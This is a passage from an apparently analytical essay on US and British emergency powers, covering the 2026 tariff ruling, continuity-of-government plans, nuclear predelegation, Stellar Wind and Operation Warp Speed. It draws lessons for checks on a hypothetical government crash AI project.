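Only three of the six relied on the major questions doctrine, under which the executive needs clear permission from Congress to claim a power of vast economic or political importance. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026) sets out the split:

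- Roberts, Neil Gorsuch and Amy Coney Barrett applied the doctrine. They refused to make an exception for emergencies, and Roberts quoted Jackson's suspicion that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies".
- Elena Kagan, Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson thought the ordinary meaning of the statute was enough to decide the case.
- Brett Kavanaugh, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito dissented. They thought that "regulate" covers tariffs, and that the doctrine should not extend to a law about foreign affairs.

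Therefore, the companies in the data centre example could not count on the doctrine. If the president relied on a vague phrase in an old statute, Roberts's group would probably be sceptical. Kagan's group would look closely at the words, and might accept a phrase that plainly covered taking over equipment. The dissenters might treat a race against a foreign rival as foreign affairs and defer more to the president.

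The majority also did not have to decide whether the emergencies were real. The government argued that courts could not review the declarations at all, but the case concerned what IEEPA allows once an emergency exists, so the majority could leave that question open. The ruling would therefore do little to restrain a president who acted on a false alarm about a rival's AI, as long as the statute clearly granted the power used.

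Customs started collecting the tariffs on 4 February 2025, 381 days before the ruling, and stopped on 24 February 2026, according to Thompson Hine's *IEEPA-Based Tariffs Ending February 24, 2026* (2026). Truman's seizure, by contrast, lasted 55 days. A trade court had found the tariffs unlawful in May 2025, but the lower courts suspended their own decisions while the government appealed. Economists at the University of Pennsylvania estimated that the government collected up to $182 billion in the meantime, as reported in The Standard's *Trump's tariff refunds may total up to $182 billion, estimates find*. By the end of July it had paid back roughly $100 billion, including interest, according to Mexico Business News' *US Clears US$100 Billion in Tariff Refunds*.

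A refund with interest is a fairly good remedy for an unlawful tax, at least for the importer, but a laboratory has no equivalent remedy once the government has copied its most advanced model and spent a year developing it further.

Congress did even less to stop the tariffs. The Senate voted 51 to 48 in April 2025 to end the emergency concerning Canada, but House leaders used a procedural rule to block a vote for most of the following year. When the rule expired in February 2026, the House voted 219 to 211 to end the emergency, nine days before the Court ruled. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The House Votes to Rein in Trump's Canada Tariffs* put the chances of overriding a veto "between zero and nil". It also noted that some Republicans who privately opposed the tariffs had voted to keep them because they saw little point in angering Trump over a resolution he would veto.

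After the ruling, Trump imposed new tariffs under a trade law that caps them at 15% and 150 days, limits that the old tariffs lacked. His own lawyers had told an appeals court that this law had no "obvious application" to trade deficits.

### Britain's seven days

Jackson thought emergency powers were compatible with free government only if someone other than the executive controlled them. He contrasted Weimar Germany, where governments suspended individual rights more than 250 times in thirteen years, with wartime Britain, where ministers had enormous powers but Parliament could dismiss them.

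Britain's current emergency law, the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, allows ministers to make emergency regulations without asking Parliament first. These can do nearly anything an act of Parliament could, including confiscating property without compensation. But ministers must put the regulations before Parliament as soon as they reasonably can, and the regulations lapse seven days later unless both houses approve them. Even approved regulations expire after 30 days, although ministers can make new ones. Parliament can amend or cancel regulations at any time, and if it is away for more than a few days, its officers must recall it.

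An American emergency continues for as long as the president renews it unless Congress ends it, whereas British emergency regulations lapse within about a week unless Parliament approves them. To keep its powers, a British government therefore needs a majority in both houses, while an American president needs just over a third of one house, which is enough to sustain a veto.

The 2004 Act also defines an emergency as war, terrorism or an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment, such as loss of life or disruption to energy supplies or communications. An AI system attacking the power grid would qualify, but a report that a rival's laboratory had pulled ahead probably would not. Ministers who wanted to seize data centres on the basis of such a report would then need a different existing law or a new one.

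The British deadlines are less strict in practice than they look. A prime minister usually has a majority in the House of Commons and can expect its approval. More importantly, ministers did not use the 2004 Act even in the Covid-19 pandemic. They used a new act passed for the purpose and public health law, which let many restrictions take effect weeks before Parliament voted on them. Truman likewise avoided a procedure he found too slow. A strict deadline in one statute may not achieve much if the government can act under another statute with looser rules.

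### Timing and the reform bills

Very little in American emergency law stops a president from acting in the first place. The main obstacles beforehand are the conditions in each statute, such as a required investigation or hearing, and they work only if the president's own lawyers take them seriously. Once an emergency is under way, Congress can vote to end it but will usually need a two-thirds majority. Courts can also intervene during an emergency, as they did over the steel mills. In the tariff case, judges mostly acted too late to do so because the lower courts put the rulings on hold, and the remaining question for importers was how to get refunds.

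The main reform idea is to make emergencies lapse unless Congress approves them, roughly as in Britain. The *National Emergencies Reform Act of 2025*, a House bill from Representative Steve Cohen, would end an emergency after Congress had been in session for 20 days, unless it passed a law approving the emergency. Congress would also have to approve each yearly renewal, and no emergency could last more than five years. If Congress withheld approval, the president could not declare a new emergency over much the same circumstances for the rest of the term. The president also could not use emergency powers to fund a project for which Congress had refused money, a limit aimed at cases like the border wall.

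Cohen's bill would leave most IEEPA emergencies under the existing rules, so it would not have stopped the tariffs. The Congressional Research Service notes that other bills in the same Congress would require lawmakers to approve tariffs before a president could impose them. Any of these bills not enacted before that Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. *Seven Solutions to Rein In Abuses of Executive Power* (Weiser, 2026) called for stronger checks on the presidency in October, and *How Congress Should Constrain Emergency Powers* (Somin, 2026) urged Congress a month later to begin enacting limits.

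Twenty sitting days would be much better than waiting for a two-thirds vote, but a summer recess could stretch them to two months or more. In that time a government could copy a laboratory's models and hire away its researchers. Cohen's bill would cancel emergency contracts once the emergency lapsed, but it has no provision for getting a copied model back.

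## Continuity-of-government plans and orders prepared in advance

American emergency law assumes that a president can declare an emergency, Congress can vote on it and judges can hear a challenge. Since the 1950s, officials have also planned for an attack that leaves some or all of these people dead or out of contact. This continuity-of-government planning is meant to keep essential services running and someone lawfully in command. It relies partly on advance delegation, which gives authority to a subordinate or successor before an emergency. Planners also draft orders that a president would only have to sign.

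A president could prepare a crash AI project through a continuity-of-government plan or an order drafted in advance. Historians can now read parts of the older plans and see how well anyone supervised them.

### Eisenhower's letters

On 6 March 1958 President Eisenhower issued letters giving nine men authority to run parts of the government and economy in a national emergency. Six were private citizens, according to CONELRAD's *President Eisenhower Designated Private Citizens to Take Control of the Government* (2004), a release from a website on Cold War culture. Frank Stanton, the president of the broadcaster CBS, would run communications, and a CBS vice-president would run censorship. A company president who regularly fished with Eisenhower would run housing. *The president's six men* (Yen, 2004) reports that Eisenhower chose the men as much for friendship and location as for expertise.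 Location was a sensible criterion because a bomb on Washington would have killed most of the usual candidates.

It is unclear who drafted the letters. But Eisenhower had discussed emergency planning with his mobilization chief, Gordon Gray, three days earlier, according to a document list from the State Department's Office of the Historian. The appointees had to keep their status secret, and there is no sign that Eisenhower told Congress. The Senate, which normally confirms the heads of agencies, had no chance to question the appointees.

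The letters had no expiry date, and a president could withdraw them only if he knew about them. Eisenhower's staff secretary, General Andrew Goodpaster, briefed John F. Kennedy on emergency arrangements the day before Kennedy's inauguration in January 1961. Goodpaster's account, the National Security Archive's *Memorandum for Record* (1961), covers draft orders and nuclear authorizations but does not mention the letters. A Kennedy aide, Frederick Dutton, told the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, about them in late May and had to remind him in August, in a memo quoted in History News Network's *ATOMIC SECRETS* (2006). For Kennedy's first months in office, private citizens apparently held emergency powers that his staff did not know about. Kennedy eventually relieved the appointees of their duties.

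### Nuclear weapons without the president

In August 1945 Truman reserved the use of atomic bombs to the president. Once the Soviet Union could destroy Washington, a surprise attack might have left nobody with authority to respond, so Eisenhower gave senior commanders permission in advance to use nuclear weapons.

Eisenhower's orders predelegating authority to use nuclear weapons took more than three years to draft, according to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998). He asked the State and Defense Departments for a policy statement in March 1956 and approved guidelines in May 1957. In late 1959 he approved detailed instructions from the Joint Chiefs of Staff to the Atlantic, European and Strategic Air commands.

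The instructions in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* allowed a commander to act only when there was clearly no time for a decision by the president or a successor. Commanders had to make sure they did not assume this authority through "accident or misinformation", and they held it only until they could reach the president. The National Security Archive notes that Eisenhower also worried about commanders passing the authority to subordinates and wanted them to get his specific approval first.

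By 1964 the instructions covered four situations, summarized for President Johnson in *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)* (Bundy, 1964). Two were defensive, one against incoming bombers or missiles and the other against ships or submarines about to launch missiles. In these situations, commanders could fire at military targets in the air or at sea without calling the president if the delay would let the attack through. The other two were retaliation for a nuclear attack on the United States and a response to a major assault on American forces abroad. For these, commanders had to make every effort to reach the president first.

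The instructions were carefully drafted but still carried some serious dangers. In January 1961 Bundy warned Kennedy that a subordinate who could not reach him might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy left the instructions in force through the Cuban missile crisis. In early 1963 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara concluded that such delegation was against the national interest, because a commander might mistake an accidental explosion for an all-out attack. But the following year he recommended an updated version of the instructions to Johnson.

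The retaliation plan was also indiscriminate. Until October 1968, if the president died or disappeared during an attack, commanders were supposed to launch a full nuclear strike on both the Soviet Union and China, even if the attack was conventional or accidental, and regardless of which country was responsible (Burr, 2012, *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed*). President Johnson changed the plan the day after his advisers unanimously recommended doing so.

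Burr also found notes of a March 1964 meeting about who would take command if the president and vice president were both unavailable. They record that "the power is in McNamara's hands". The plan was meant to preserve lawful command, but it passed over the Speaker of the House, who was legally next in line because there was no vice president at the time. Yen describes a later programme, under President Reagan, that would have set aside the legal order of succession and installed a new president after a catastrophe.

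Congress knew something about the delegation, but its information was soon out of date. In 1957 the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked a general about advance authorization. He said there was a policy, but it would have no effect until the president approved instructions. Eisenhower had approved them by January 1960, when White House officials worried that the committee might ask again. According to Goodpaster's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, Gray suggested getting the chairman "not to permit this question to be raised or pursued". The deputy defense secretary doubted that this would work.

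During the 1964 election campaign, Johnson falsely told the public that he alone controlled the use of nuclear weapons. Bundy told him that this was inaccurate and left him open "to the charge of deception", but Johnson never corrected it. Time's *The Fear & the Facts* reported during the campaign that he had delegated authority, as his two predecessors had.

Any president could have cancelled the instructions with an order. No public record shows that one did, and research by the analyst Bruce Blair indicates that some form of delegation lasted until at least the late 1980s. Whether it is still in effect remains secret.

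### Draft orders ready for signature

Goodpaster also showed Kennedy a satchel of emergency documents. Eisenhower had initialled each one to approve its inclusion, and the first was ready to sign. These were early presidential emergency action documents, which are draft orders, proclamations and messages to Congress. A draft has no legal force until a president signs it, and a president can discard or rewrite it at any time.

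There were 56 such documents in 2017, according to the Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University's law school. None has become public, but other records describe some of the older ones. Various drafts would have declared martial law, censored the news or allowed the detention of "dangerous persons". One would have stopped production of the *Federal Register*, the journal in which the National Emergencies Act now requires presidents to publish their emergency declarations.

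The fullest recent evidence concerns reviews of draft emergency orders under President George W. Bush in 2004, 2006 and 2008. His presidential library gave the Brennan Center more than 500 pages about the reviews and withheld another 6,000. The center's *New Documents Illuminate the President's Secret, Unchecked Emergency Powers* (2022) gives a partial account based on the released pages. At least one draft concerned a wartime law that lets the president close or take over facilities for "wire communication", and the administration apparently added three more drafts on the same subject. Congress passed the law with telephones and telegrams in mind, but a president might try to apply it to the internet.

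The records also show that in June 2008 the Justice Department was revising a document because of a recent Supreme Court decision. The Brennan Center infers that the decision was *Boumediene v. Bush*, which gave prisoners at Guantanamo Bay a constitutional right to challenge their detention in court, and that the document suspended such challenges. The center found no sign that the administration withdrew any drafts or consulted Congress. The total number of drafts rose from 48 to 56.

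Outsiders learn about these drafts mainly from presidential libraries, usually long after the president has left office, and only if officials kept the records. The Presidential Records Act governs those records. In April 2026, the watchdog group American Oversight (2026) and the American Historical Association sued over a Justice Department memo about the act. In May, a federal court ordered the administration to keep complying with the act.

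### Bills to show the drafts to Congress

Presidents must report even the most sensitive covert operations to a few members of Congress, but they don't have to report the emergency drafts. Several bills would require them to. The U.S. Senate's *REPUBLIC Act* (2024), from the Kentucky Republican Rand Paul, had a section on disclosing the drafts to Congress. The House Budget Committee Democrats' *Congressional Power of the Purse Act* (2025) includes a version of Paul's bill, and also covers the president's wartime powers over communications. Another Senate bill printed the same month (U.S. Congress, 2025) has a disclosure section, as does a bill from the Maryland Democrat Jamie Raskin. The bills now before Congress face the same January deadline as the other emergency reforms.

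Disclosing draft orders to the relevant committees would be a modest check. Members would probably have to keep the drafts secret and could not veto them, but they could object before an emergency, when there would be time to rewrite them. The main argument against disclosure is that a leak could help an enemy or alarm the public. That is a fair reason to limit the number of readers, as Congress has done for covert operations.

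### The directive of 2007

President Bush approved National Security Presidential Directive 51 (NSPD-51) on 4 May 2007. The text, printed in the Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents as *Directive on National Continuity Policy* (2007), requires agencies to plan on the assumption that they will get no warning. They must arrange in advance who takes over from whom, be able to work from another site within 12 hours, and keep their most important functions going for up to 30 days.

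The directive applies in a "catastrophic emergency", which it defines as any incident that causes extraordinary casualties, damage or disruption. As under Britain's 2004 Act, an AI attack on the power grid might qualify, but a report of a rival's progress would not.

The directive gives the president no new power over Congress or the courts, because it must operate within existing law. It says the president "shall lead" the government's efforts to ensure constitutional government, but it also makes each branch responsible for its own continuity plans and describes cooperation with Congress and the courts as a matter of "comity", or courtesy between equals.

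Congress could read NSPD-51, but most of its annexes are secret. In July 2007 the White House refused to show the classified ones to Peter DeFazio, a member of the House Homeland Security Committee. A president can also replace the whole policy without asking Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service (2007), NSPD-51 revoked President Clinton's 1998 directive, which had replaced one from 1992. President Obama issued a newer continuity policy in 2016.

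### If Congress cannot meet

In October 1962 the Executive Office of the President had a plan to fly members of Congress and the Supreme Court by helicopter to Mount Weather, a classified site in the Virginia mountains. The service that would alert the Capitol by telephone operated only from 8 a.m. to 5 p.m. on weekdays. Congress also had a secret bunker under a hotel in West Virginia until the *Washington Post* revealed it in 1992.

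Even after the survivors reached safety, Congress would have vacant seats to fill. In most states the governor can fill an empty Senate seat at once, but the Constitution requires elections for House seats. Under a 2005 law, states must hold those elections within 49 days if more than 100 House seats are vacant.

Until then, the House could still act, because it needs only a majority of its living, sworn members to do business. If five members survived, three could pass a bill, though few people would think they had much of a mandate. Injured or stranded members might be a bigger problem, because they count towards the total but cannot attend. A House rule allows a smaller quorum after several days of failed roll calls, but lawyers disagree about whether the rule is constitutional. In 2003 a private commission proposed a constitutional amendment to allow temporary replacements, but Congress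 has not adopted it.

A president could start a great deal in those weeks. Even the stricter time limits in Steve Cohen's reform bill would not help, because they count only days when Congress is in session. One of the documents in Eisenhower's satchel would have called Congress into session, so his planners had considered this problem.

### One person and a few minutes

The president still has sole authority to order the use of American nuclear weapons. Military and civilian advisers would normally brief the president first, including on the legal issues (The Republic of Agora, 2025), but none of them can veto the order.

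The usual argument for letting the president alone order a nuclear strike is speed. Missiles could reach the United States in about half an hour, or less from a submarine close to shore, so there might be only minutes to decide before they destroyed American missiles on the ground. An enemy might also be more tempted to attack if it thought a committee had to agree on the response. And sole authority keeps the decision with an elected civilian, which the advance instructions of the 1950s did not always do.

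The argument from speed is strong only for retaliation. A president considering a first strike would often have time to consult others, and even after an attack, the submarines at sea would probably survive to retaliate later. Most reform proposals therefore concern first use. Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu have repeatedly introduced a bill to forbid a first strike unless Congress has declared war and expressly authorized one. In 2018 the scholars Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman proposed requiring the defense secretary to certify that a first-use order came from the president, and the attorney general to certify that it was legal. The president can dismiss both officials, but doing so would take time and alert others.

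Few decisions about a crash AI project, apart from an emergency shutdown, would have to be made in minutes, so most of them are more like deciding to launch a nuclear first strike than deciding to retaliate.

### Calm review and easy signatures

The best argument for preparing orders in advance is that lawyers and officials can examine them when there is no crisis. The Justice Department's work in 2008 and the 1968 change to the nuclear instructions are good examples. If a president had to improvise an order overnight, the staff might not have time to notice that it was illegal or would start a war with a country that had done nothing.

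But preparation also removes a delay that can be useful. While officials are still drafting an order, they may discover that the alarm was false, or someone may object. If the order is already written, a frightened president only has to sign it. Secrecy makes this worse because everyone who reviews the draft works for the president. Officials inside the government took nearly nine years to remove the automatic strike on China, although McNamara and Bundy had both seen dangers in advance delegation much earlier.

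There is no public evidence of a prepared order for AI. The closest known examples concern other technology. A copy of the 1998 directive from the Aerospace Corporation (2021) lists a "technological emergency" among the threats to government. The Clinton Presidential Library's collection on emergency powers and draft orders includes papers on Y2K, the fear that computers would fail when the year changed to 2000. The latest public count of the drafts dates from 2017, and their current contents are secret, so an order for AI may still exist.

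## Secret surveillance after 2001 and the open vaccine programme of 2020

On 4 October 2001, three weeks after the 11 September attacks, President George W. Bush signed a secret order that let the National Security Agency (NSA) conduct surveillance inside the United States without a court's permission. On 15 May 2020 the Trump administration announced Operation Warp Speed, a programme to develop Covid-19 vaccines in months instead of years. In both cases officials believed that people would die if they delayed, and they changed or skipped ordinary procedures to save time. Very few people knew about the surveillance for its first four years, while anyone could follow the vaccine programme in the newspapers. Surveillance and vaccine development are different jobs, so the comparison is rough, but it gives some idea of which checks still work when a programme is secret.

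### One lawyer and 43 authorizations

Under the surveillance programme, code-named Stellar Wind, the NSA intercepted international phone calls and e-mails when it had reason to think that one party belonged to al-Qaeda or an allied group. It also collected records of calls and e-mails in bulk, which showed who had contacted whom but not what they said. Congress later ordered the inspectors general (internal watchdogs) of five agencies to investigate. They published a summary, the *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (Offices of the Inspectors General, 2009). The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG) also wrote a much longer *Review of the Department of Justice's Involvement with the President's Surveillance Program* (2009). According to DOJ OIG, the government released parts of the review in 2015 after the *New York Times* sued.

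The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) normally required an order from a special court for this kind of interception. In an emergency, the act already allowed the attorney general to approve surveillance for up to 72 hours before applying to the court, and the president could authorize it without a court order for 15 days after Congress declared war. But intelligence officials thought the applications took too much time and paperwork. Truman's lawyers had made roughly the same complaint about the Defense Production Act in 1952.

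John Yoo, a deputy in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, wrote the legal opinions supporting the programme. That office advises the executive branch on what the law allows. Its lawyers normally review one another's work, but Yoo worked alone, and even his supervisor did not know about the programme. His first opinion on it came four weeks after Bush's order. Attorney General John Ashcroft had certified the order as lawful on the day he first heard of the programme.

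Yoo argued that FISA could not restrict the president's power to conduct searches for national security. He mentioned neither the law's 15-day provision, which suggests that Congress had considered war and meant the law to apply in it, nor the steel seizure case. Under Justice Jackson's opinion in that case, Bush's power was probably "at its lowest ebb", because he was ignoring a procedure that Congress had laid down.

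Bush's order was temporary. He issued 43 authorizations, one every 45 days on average, and each repeated the finding that an extraordinary emergency existed. Before each renewal, intelligence analysts described the current threat, the Office of Legal Counsel considered whether that threat still justified warrantless searches, and the attorney general certified the order. Steven Bradbury, who later ran that office, told the Justice Department's inspector general that the main purpose of the renewals was to make officials reconsider the programme's value and whether it was still needed. On paper, this was stricter than the annual consent in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which came with no such review.

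In practice the review became routine. According to the Offices of the Inspectors General, the CIA analysts who wrote the first threat assessments did not know their purpose. The CIA director's chief of staff added a closing paragraph, originally from a White House official, saying that terrorists were able and willing to attack the country again. If an assessment did not make a compelling case, the agency's lawyers asked the analysts for more information. People who worked on later assessments called them the "scary memos". No intelligence director ever declined to sign, and the Justice Department certified each of the first 22 authorizations. The threat was real, and the analysts considered the evidence for it overwhelming, but nobody in the process had the job of arguing that the programme should end.

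### Four members of Congress and one judge

On 25 October 2001 the White House briefed four members of Congress, the leaders of the two intelligence committees, on the secret surveillance programme. Officials held 17 briefings in the four years before the press found out about it. Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, recalled that no member suggested stopping it. Like the congressional leaders who were told about the atomic bomb in 1944, these members could not raise it with their colleagues.

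The White House also restricted what the courts knew. From January 2002, only one of the FISA court's 11 judges, the presiding judge, knew about Stellar Wind. Colleen Kollar-Kotelly, who became presiding judge that May, went to the White House to read a letter from Yoo on the programme's legal basis, but could not keep a copy or take notes. She repeatedly asked the government to tell her colleagues about the programme, and it refused.

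Kollar-Kotelly had no case that let her rule on the programme. But the government needed her court's orders for its other terrorism investigations, which gave her some power over the government that members of Congress lacked. She made the Justice Department keep anything derived from Stellar Wind out of its applications. This prevented the court from approving surveillance based on evidence that might have been obtained illegally, but it did not protect the people whose calls the NSA was already intercepting.

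### March 2004, day by day

Yoo left in May 2003. His replacement on the programme, Patrick Philbin, read the opinions and found that they did not address parts of the law and misdescribed some of what the NSA was doing. Jack Goldsmith, who became head of the Office of Legal Counsel in October, agreed. According to the news site NWA Online, David Addington, Vice President Dick Cheney's counsel, had resisted telling Goldsmith and the new deputy attorney general, James Comey, about the programme. Comey learned of it in late January 2004, and the authorization then in force was due to expire on 11 March.

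On Thursday 4 March Comey explained the legal problems to Ashcroft, who agreed with him. Later that day Ashcroft went into hospital with severe pancreatitis. On Friday Goldsmith advised that Comey could act as attorney general. Bush's counsel, Alberto Gonzales, asked Goldsmith for a letter saying that Yoo's opinions covered the programme. The lawyers reread the opinions and decided they did not. On Saturday Goldsmith and Philbin went to the White House and told Gonzales and Addington that some activities had to stop. On Sunday the White House officials replied that they disagreed.

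On Tuesday 9 March Gonzales asked for a "30-day bridge", by the end of which Ashcroft might be well enough to sign. Goldsmith refused. At noon Cheney held a meeting without the Justice Department lawyers and suggested that Bush might have to proceed without the department's approval. Robert Mueller, the director of the FBI, answered, "I could have a problem with that". That afternoon Cheney warned Comey that he would be risking thousands of lives. Comey said he could not support the programme unless the White House changed it.

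On Wednesday afternoon Cheney briefed the "Gang of Eight", the party leaders in both houses and the senior members of the intelligence committees. Nobody from the Justice Department attended. In notes he wrote some days later, Gonzales said the members wanted the programme to continue, but he left a gap for the remarks of Nancy Pelosi, the House Democratic leader, and filled it in afterwards. Pelosi and two of the senators later denied there had been a consensus. By Gonzales's account, another Democrat, Jane Harman, suggested that a different branch of government should have a role.

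Bush then sent Gonzales and Andrew Card, his chief of staff, to Ashcroft's hospital room with the new authorization. Ashcroft's aide warned Comey, who raced there and arrived first. Ashcroft was in intensive care and heavily medicated, but he set out his objections to the programme and pointed out that Comey was now in charge. Gonzales and Card left after five minutes without his signature.

On Thursday 11 March Bush signed the order anyway, and Gonzales certified it in place of the attorney general. The order stated that the president's powers as commander-in-chief overrode FISA. Addington had asked Hayden whether the NSA would continue without the Justice Department's approval, and Hayden had said it would. Hayden told the department's inspector general that the members of Congress briefed on Wednesday had supported continuing, that the department had approved the programme for two and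 a half years, and that his own lawyers thought it legal. The secret briefings and Yoo's flawed opinions therefore helped the White House get round the department's refusal.

Comey and Goldsmith drafted resignation letters, and several colleagues were ready to resign too. At about 1:30 on Friday morning, Mueller wrote by hand that he would withdraw the FBI from the programme, and that he would resign if Bush ordered the FBI to continue without further legal advice from the attorney general. Comey and Mueller each saw Bush alone that day. According to Comey, Bush did not seem to have known how serious the objections were, although the department had been raising them with his staff for weeks. Comey told him that Mueller was about to resign. Bush told Mueller to work with Comey and the agencies on the legal problems.

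Comey nevertheless let his department keep cooperating with the NSA for the time being, because Goldsmith advised that the president's reading of the law bound the whole executive branch. On Sunday 14 March, lawyers from the agencies finally reviewed the question together. Kollar-Kotelly also learned that the attorney general had not certified the new authorization, and prepared to insist that Stellar Wind be kept completely separate from her court's cases. The Office of Legal Counsel thought this separation would have "virtually crippled" terrorism applications under FISA.

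On Tuesday 16 March Comey wrote that he could find no legal basis for some of the activities. Gonzales replied that Bush had settled the question for the executive branch, but also asked Mueller whether he would resign if Bush went ahead. Mueller said he would have to consider it seriously. The next day Bush decided to change the programme and stop the activities the department could not support.

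Gonzales later denied that the prospect of resignations was the reason, and declined to elaborate. But that prospect very likely played some part, given what he had asked Mueller the day before.

The declassified review still blacks out what Bush stopped. According to a draft NSA report leaked in 2013 by Edward Snowden, a contractor, Bush stopped the bulk collection of internet records, such as the addresses on e-mails. In July 2004 Kollar-Kotelly approved e-mail record collection under a different part of FISA. The NSA went on to violate her order, but at least a judge had now set limits and could ask about the violations. The refusal interrupted the collection for about four months and put it under a court. That was a substantial achievement, though far less than ending the collection.

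### Disclosure and the law of 2008

The public knew nothing about this until December 2005, when the *New York Times* reported that the NSA was intercepting calls and e-mails without warrants. The editors had held the story for about a year at the administration's request. Bush confirmed that part of the programme the next day. Over the next thirteen months, officials briefed members of Congress and their staff about 32 times, nearly twice as many times as in the previous four years.

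The government moved the rest of the programme under the FISA court in stages, and the last presidential authorization expired on 1 February 2007. In July 2008 Congress passed the FISA Amendments Act. It let the government intercept, inside the United States, the communications of any foreigner it reasonably believed to be abroad, as long as gathering foreign intelligence was a significant purpose. The Offices of the Inspectors General note that this power was broader than the interception Bush had acknowledged, which covered only al-Qaeda and its allies. The Act also protected the phone companies from lawsuits over their help with the programme.

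Exposure did not end the surveillance, which disappointed people who had hoped it would. But in 2008 Congress debated the power, voted for it, set an expiry date and ordered the investigation that made the events of March 2004 public in detail. That debate was incomplete, because the government did not confirm the bulk collection of phone records until 2013, after Snowden's leaks.

The inspectors general also asked whether the programme had worked, and concluded that it had generally played a limited role in the FBI's counterterrorism work. Most of its leads had no connection to terrorism. The CIA had not routinely recorded whether the information helped its operations. Hayden argued that the programme was valuable because it covered an important "quadrant" of terrorist communications, and watching it can matter even if nothing turns up there. The FBI made limited assessments of the programme's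 value in 2004 and 2006, and its leaders concluded that it was useful. But the bureau did not survey the programme more comprehensively until 2006, after Bush had renewed it more than thirty times.

### A programme in the open

Operation Warp Speed was a partnership between the Defense Department and the Department of Health and Human Services. Its published goal was 300 million vaccine doses, with the first available by January 2021. *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, lists five pandemic relief laws that Congress passed in 2020. By the end of that year, the two departments had committed about $13 billion to vaccines.

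The managers sped up the work much as General Groves had in the 1940s. They backed six vaccines of three types because nobody knew which would work. Companies combined or overlapped trial phases, and some ran animal studies at the same time as human ones. Most of the companies began large-scale manufacturing before they had results, and the government bore much of the financial risk. The Army Corps of Engineers, which had built the atomic bomb factories, oversaw the expansion of vaccine plants. By December officials had used the Defense Production Act to put 18 supply contracts ahead of other customers' orders.

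Most of these shortcuts put money at risk rather than patients. If a vaccine had failed, the government would have had to discard millions of doses. Every company still tested its vaccine on a small number of people before starting a large trial, and GAO found that development generally followed traditional practice.

An outsider could find out far more about Warp Speed while it was running than Albert Engel ever learned about the bomb. GAO ran a public website that tracked each vaccine, and a later GAO audit set out the terms on which the government would pay for production or end the contracts. GAO also reported that the programme had not met its overall goal. By 31 January 2021 the companies had released 63.7 million doses, about a third of the 200 million due by the end of March. But the programme was not fully open. In November 2020 GAO called for more transparency about emergency authorizations,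 and the health news site STAT later reported that the administration had quietly taken about $10 billion for vaccine contracts from a fund meant for hospitals.

### The dispute over two months of safety data

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), not the people who ran Warp Speed, decided whether to authorize a vaccine. In a declared emergency, the FDA can authorize an unapproved product that meets certain legal criteria. Peter Marks, the head of the FDA's vaccine centre, had helped plan Warp Speed but left it early on and returned to the agency. In August 2020 he told Reuters that he would resign if the FDA authorized a vaccine before anyone had shown that it was safe and effective.

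In September the FDA prepared guidance for the companies. The agency wanted at least half of the participants in a large trial to be followed for two months after their last dose, because serious side effects of vaccines usually appear within several weeks. The Pfizer and Moderna trials had started in late July and both vaccines needed two doses, so the standard made it practically impossible to authorize either before the presidential election on 3 November.

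Trump said on 23 September that the White House might not approve the guidance, and suggested it was political. His staff delayed the guidance for about two weeks. On 6 October the FDA published the two-month standard anyway, in papers for a public meeting of its outside advisers. The White House cleared the full guidance the same day, while Trump complained on Twitter of a "political hit job".

The FDA kept to the standard. Pfizer applied for authorization on 20 November, once it had the safety data. The FDA authorized Pfizer's vaccine on 11 December and Moderna's a week later. According to GAO, both decisions were based on trials that showed about 95% efficacy and on about two months of monitoring.

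The law protected the FDA less than this outcome suggests. The guidance was not binding, and Trump could have dismissed the commissioner, Stephen Hahn, whose superior, the health secretary, helped oversee Warp Speed. On the day of the first authorization, newspapers reported that the White House chief of staff had told Hahn to approve the vaccine by that evening or resign, an account Hahn called untrue. But Trump could not have overruled the FDA secretly, because the standard was public, outside experts were going to discuss it in public, and nine vaccine makers had pledged to wait for the results of their large trials.

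Waiting was harmful, because more than a thousand Americans a day were dying of Covid-19 by November. The two-month standard probably accounted for little of the delay. Pfizer announced its first efficacy results on 9 November and applied eleven days later, and the FDA's review then took three weeks. The vaccines turned out to be very safe, so the standard did not prevent a disaster. Its main benefit was probably to public confidence, since about six in ten Americans told pollsters in September that they feared political pressure would rush the FDA.

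### Why the refusals worked

Comey and the FDA both had an advantage because somebody needed their signature by a certain time. Comey only had to decline to sign something the White House had put in front of him, whereas Truman would have had to raise the question of stopping the bomb himself in July 1945. But the renewal date made no difference for two and a half years, because until 2003 Ashcroft's only legal advice came from Yoo. Ashcroft had asked the White House to let his deputy and his chief of staff in on the secret, but he did not succeed. If he had fallen ill a year earlier, the official standing in for him would not have known what he was signing.

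The attorney general's signature was also a weaker check than it looked, because no law required him to certify Stellar Wind. Gonzales said that the certification reassured the NSA and the private companies helping it, and would be useful if Congress ever investigated. When Comey refused to sign, Bush had his own lawyer sign instead. Vaccine makers had no such substitute for the FDA's authorization, and could not have sold any doses for general use without it.

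The only check left in March 2004 was the threat to resign. Joseph Rotblat had resigned alone from the atomic bomb project, under orders not to say why, and the work went on as before. But if the head of the FBI and much of the Justice Department's leadership had left in the same week, reporters would have asked questions. Goldsmith worried that the resignations would cause a panic and expose the programme. The threat may have worked partly for that reason. If so, even this check relied on the possibility of publicity. It also relied on the White House needing these particular people, and a government with very capable AI might need fewer such officials.

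Warp Speed's other strength was that the officials who decided on release were not responsible for meeting the production target. By contrast, the Military Policy Committee of 1942 was in charge of both making the bomb and planning its use, and the Bush White House started Stellar Wind, controlled who knew about it and decided whether it was legal. A government could copy the vaccine arrangement for AI by giving the release decision to an independent regulator, but the regulator would have to decide before developers began using the model inside the laboratory.

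### What an enemy could learn

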